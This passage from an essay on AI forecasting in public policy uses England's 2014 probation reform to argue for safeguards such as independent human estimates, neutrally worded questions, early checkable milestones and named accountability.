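All these objections compare AI with a standard that policymaking often fails to meet. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching four men from the same school invent a policy one night in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. They too relied on a counterfactual, an unwritten assumption about what would happen with and without the policy.

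Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice began in 2014 without a pilot. The reform paid 21 private companies, partly by results, to supervise lower-risk offenders. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who committed new crimes fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Officials had no early sign of trouble because figures on reoffending took two years to arrive.

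Even this verdict is partly counterfactual, since reoffending might also have got worse under the old system. An AI forecaster given the ministry's assumptions might have produced the same £10.4 billion estimate. But it would have had a real advantage over the original process, because it could also have produced a second estimate in an hour with different assumptions, and an opponent of the reform could have used it to do the same.

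*Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* argues that policy comes down to predicting what the future will be like and how an intervention would change it, and that reports rarely make either prediction explicit. AI forecasts could improve decisions just by putting those predictions in writing, even if the forecasts were mediocre.

There is a strong case for using AI forecasts as one input to policy decisions, but a weaker one for relying on them. Officials' unrecorded guesses vary, and colleagues feel free to argue with them. If officials are instead given a single forecast with a percentage attached, they may stop debating too soon.

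### Safeguards

Most of these risks come from choices people make before and after the model produces a forecast, so departments can do a lot to reduce them without waiting for better models. The probation reform shows what that might involve.

The officials would write down their own estimates before anyone opened the software, because estimates made after seeing the AI's number would not be independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them revise. If the officials predicted a 2% fall in reoffending and the AI predicted a 4% rise, the average would be a 1% rise, and the 6-point gap would be a reason to find out what each had missed.

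Someone other than the reform's sponsor would write the question. It would describe the alternative as fully as the reform, including improvements the existing service would probably make anyway. It would also list the assumptions about what other people would do, and leave out the minister's opinion. The team would set the wording, the models and the number of runs in advance, and keep every answer. Models from different companies are worth including, but they will share many errors, so at least one estimate should come from people working from different evidence, such as probation officers.

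In a separate request, each model would be asked to look for confounders and other reasons why its forecast might not describe the reform's effect. Okumura suggests giving this job to a second AI system that does not help write the proposal. This makes sense because the models in the experiment readily found the problems when asked to look for them.

The record would also include forecasts that could be checked early. Reoffending figures take two years, but a department can count within months how many offenders have met their probation officer. If the forecast assumed 90% and the figure is 50%, ministers have a reason to step in long before the reoffending data arrive. GiveWell already publishes forecasts of milestones and of its own future decisions, and has put some on Metaculus so that outsiders can make competing forecasts. Governments could do the same for any policy that isn't secret.

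For a large program, Luo and colleagues would add a public record of who commissioned the work, chose the scenarios and checked the results. Whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, and the people it affects should have a formal way to contest it. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and a person to be responsible from there. In practice, a named official would sign a short explanation, in their own words, of why they followed the forecast or didn't, so that they couldn't simply cite the model.

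A full version of this process would take weeks, and many decisions are due the next morning. Even on that deadline, an official can write down their own guess before asking the AI, ask the question once in neutral words, and save the answer where an auditor can find it.
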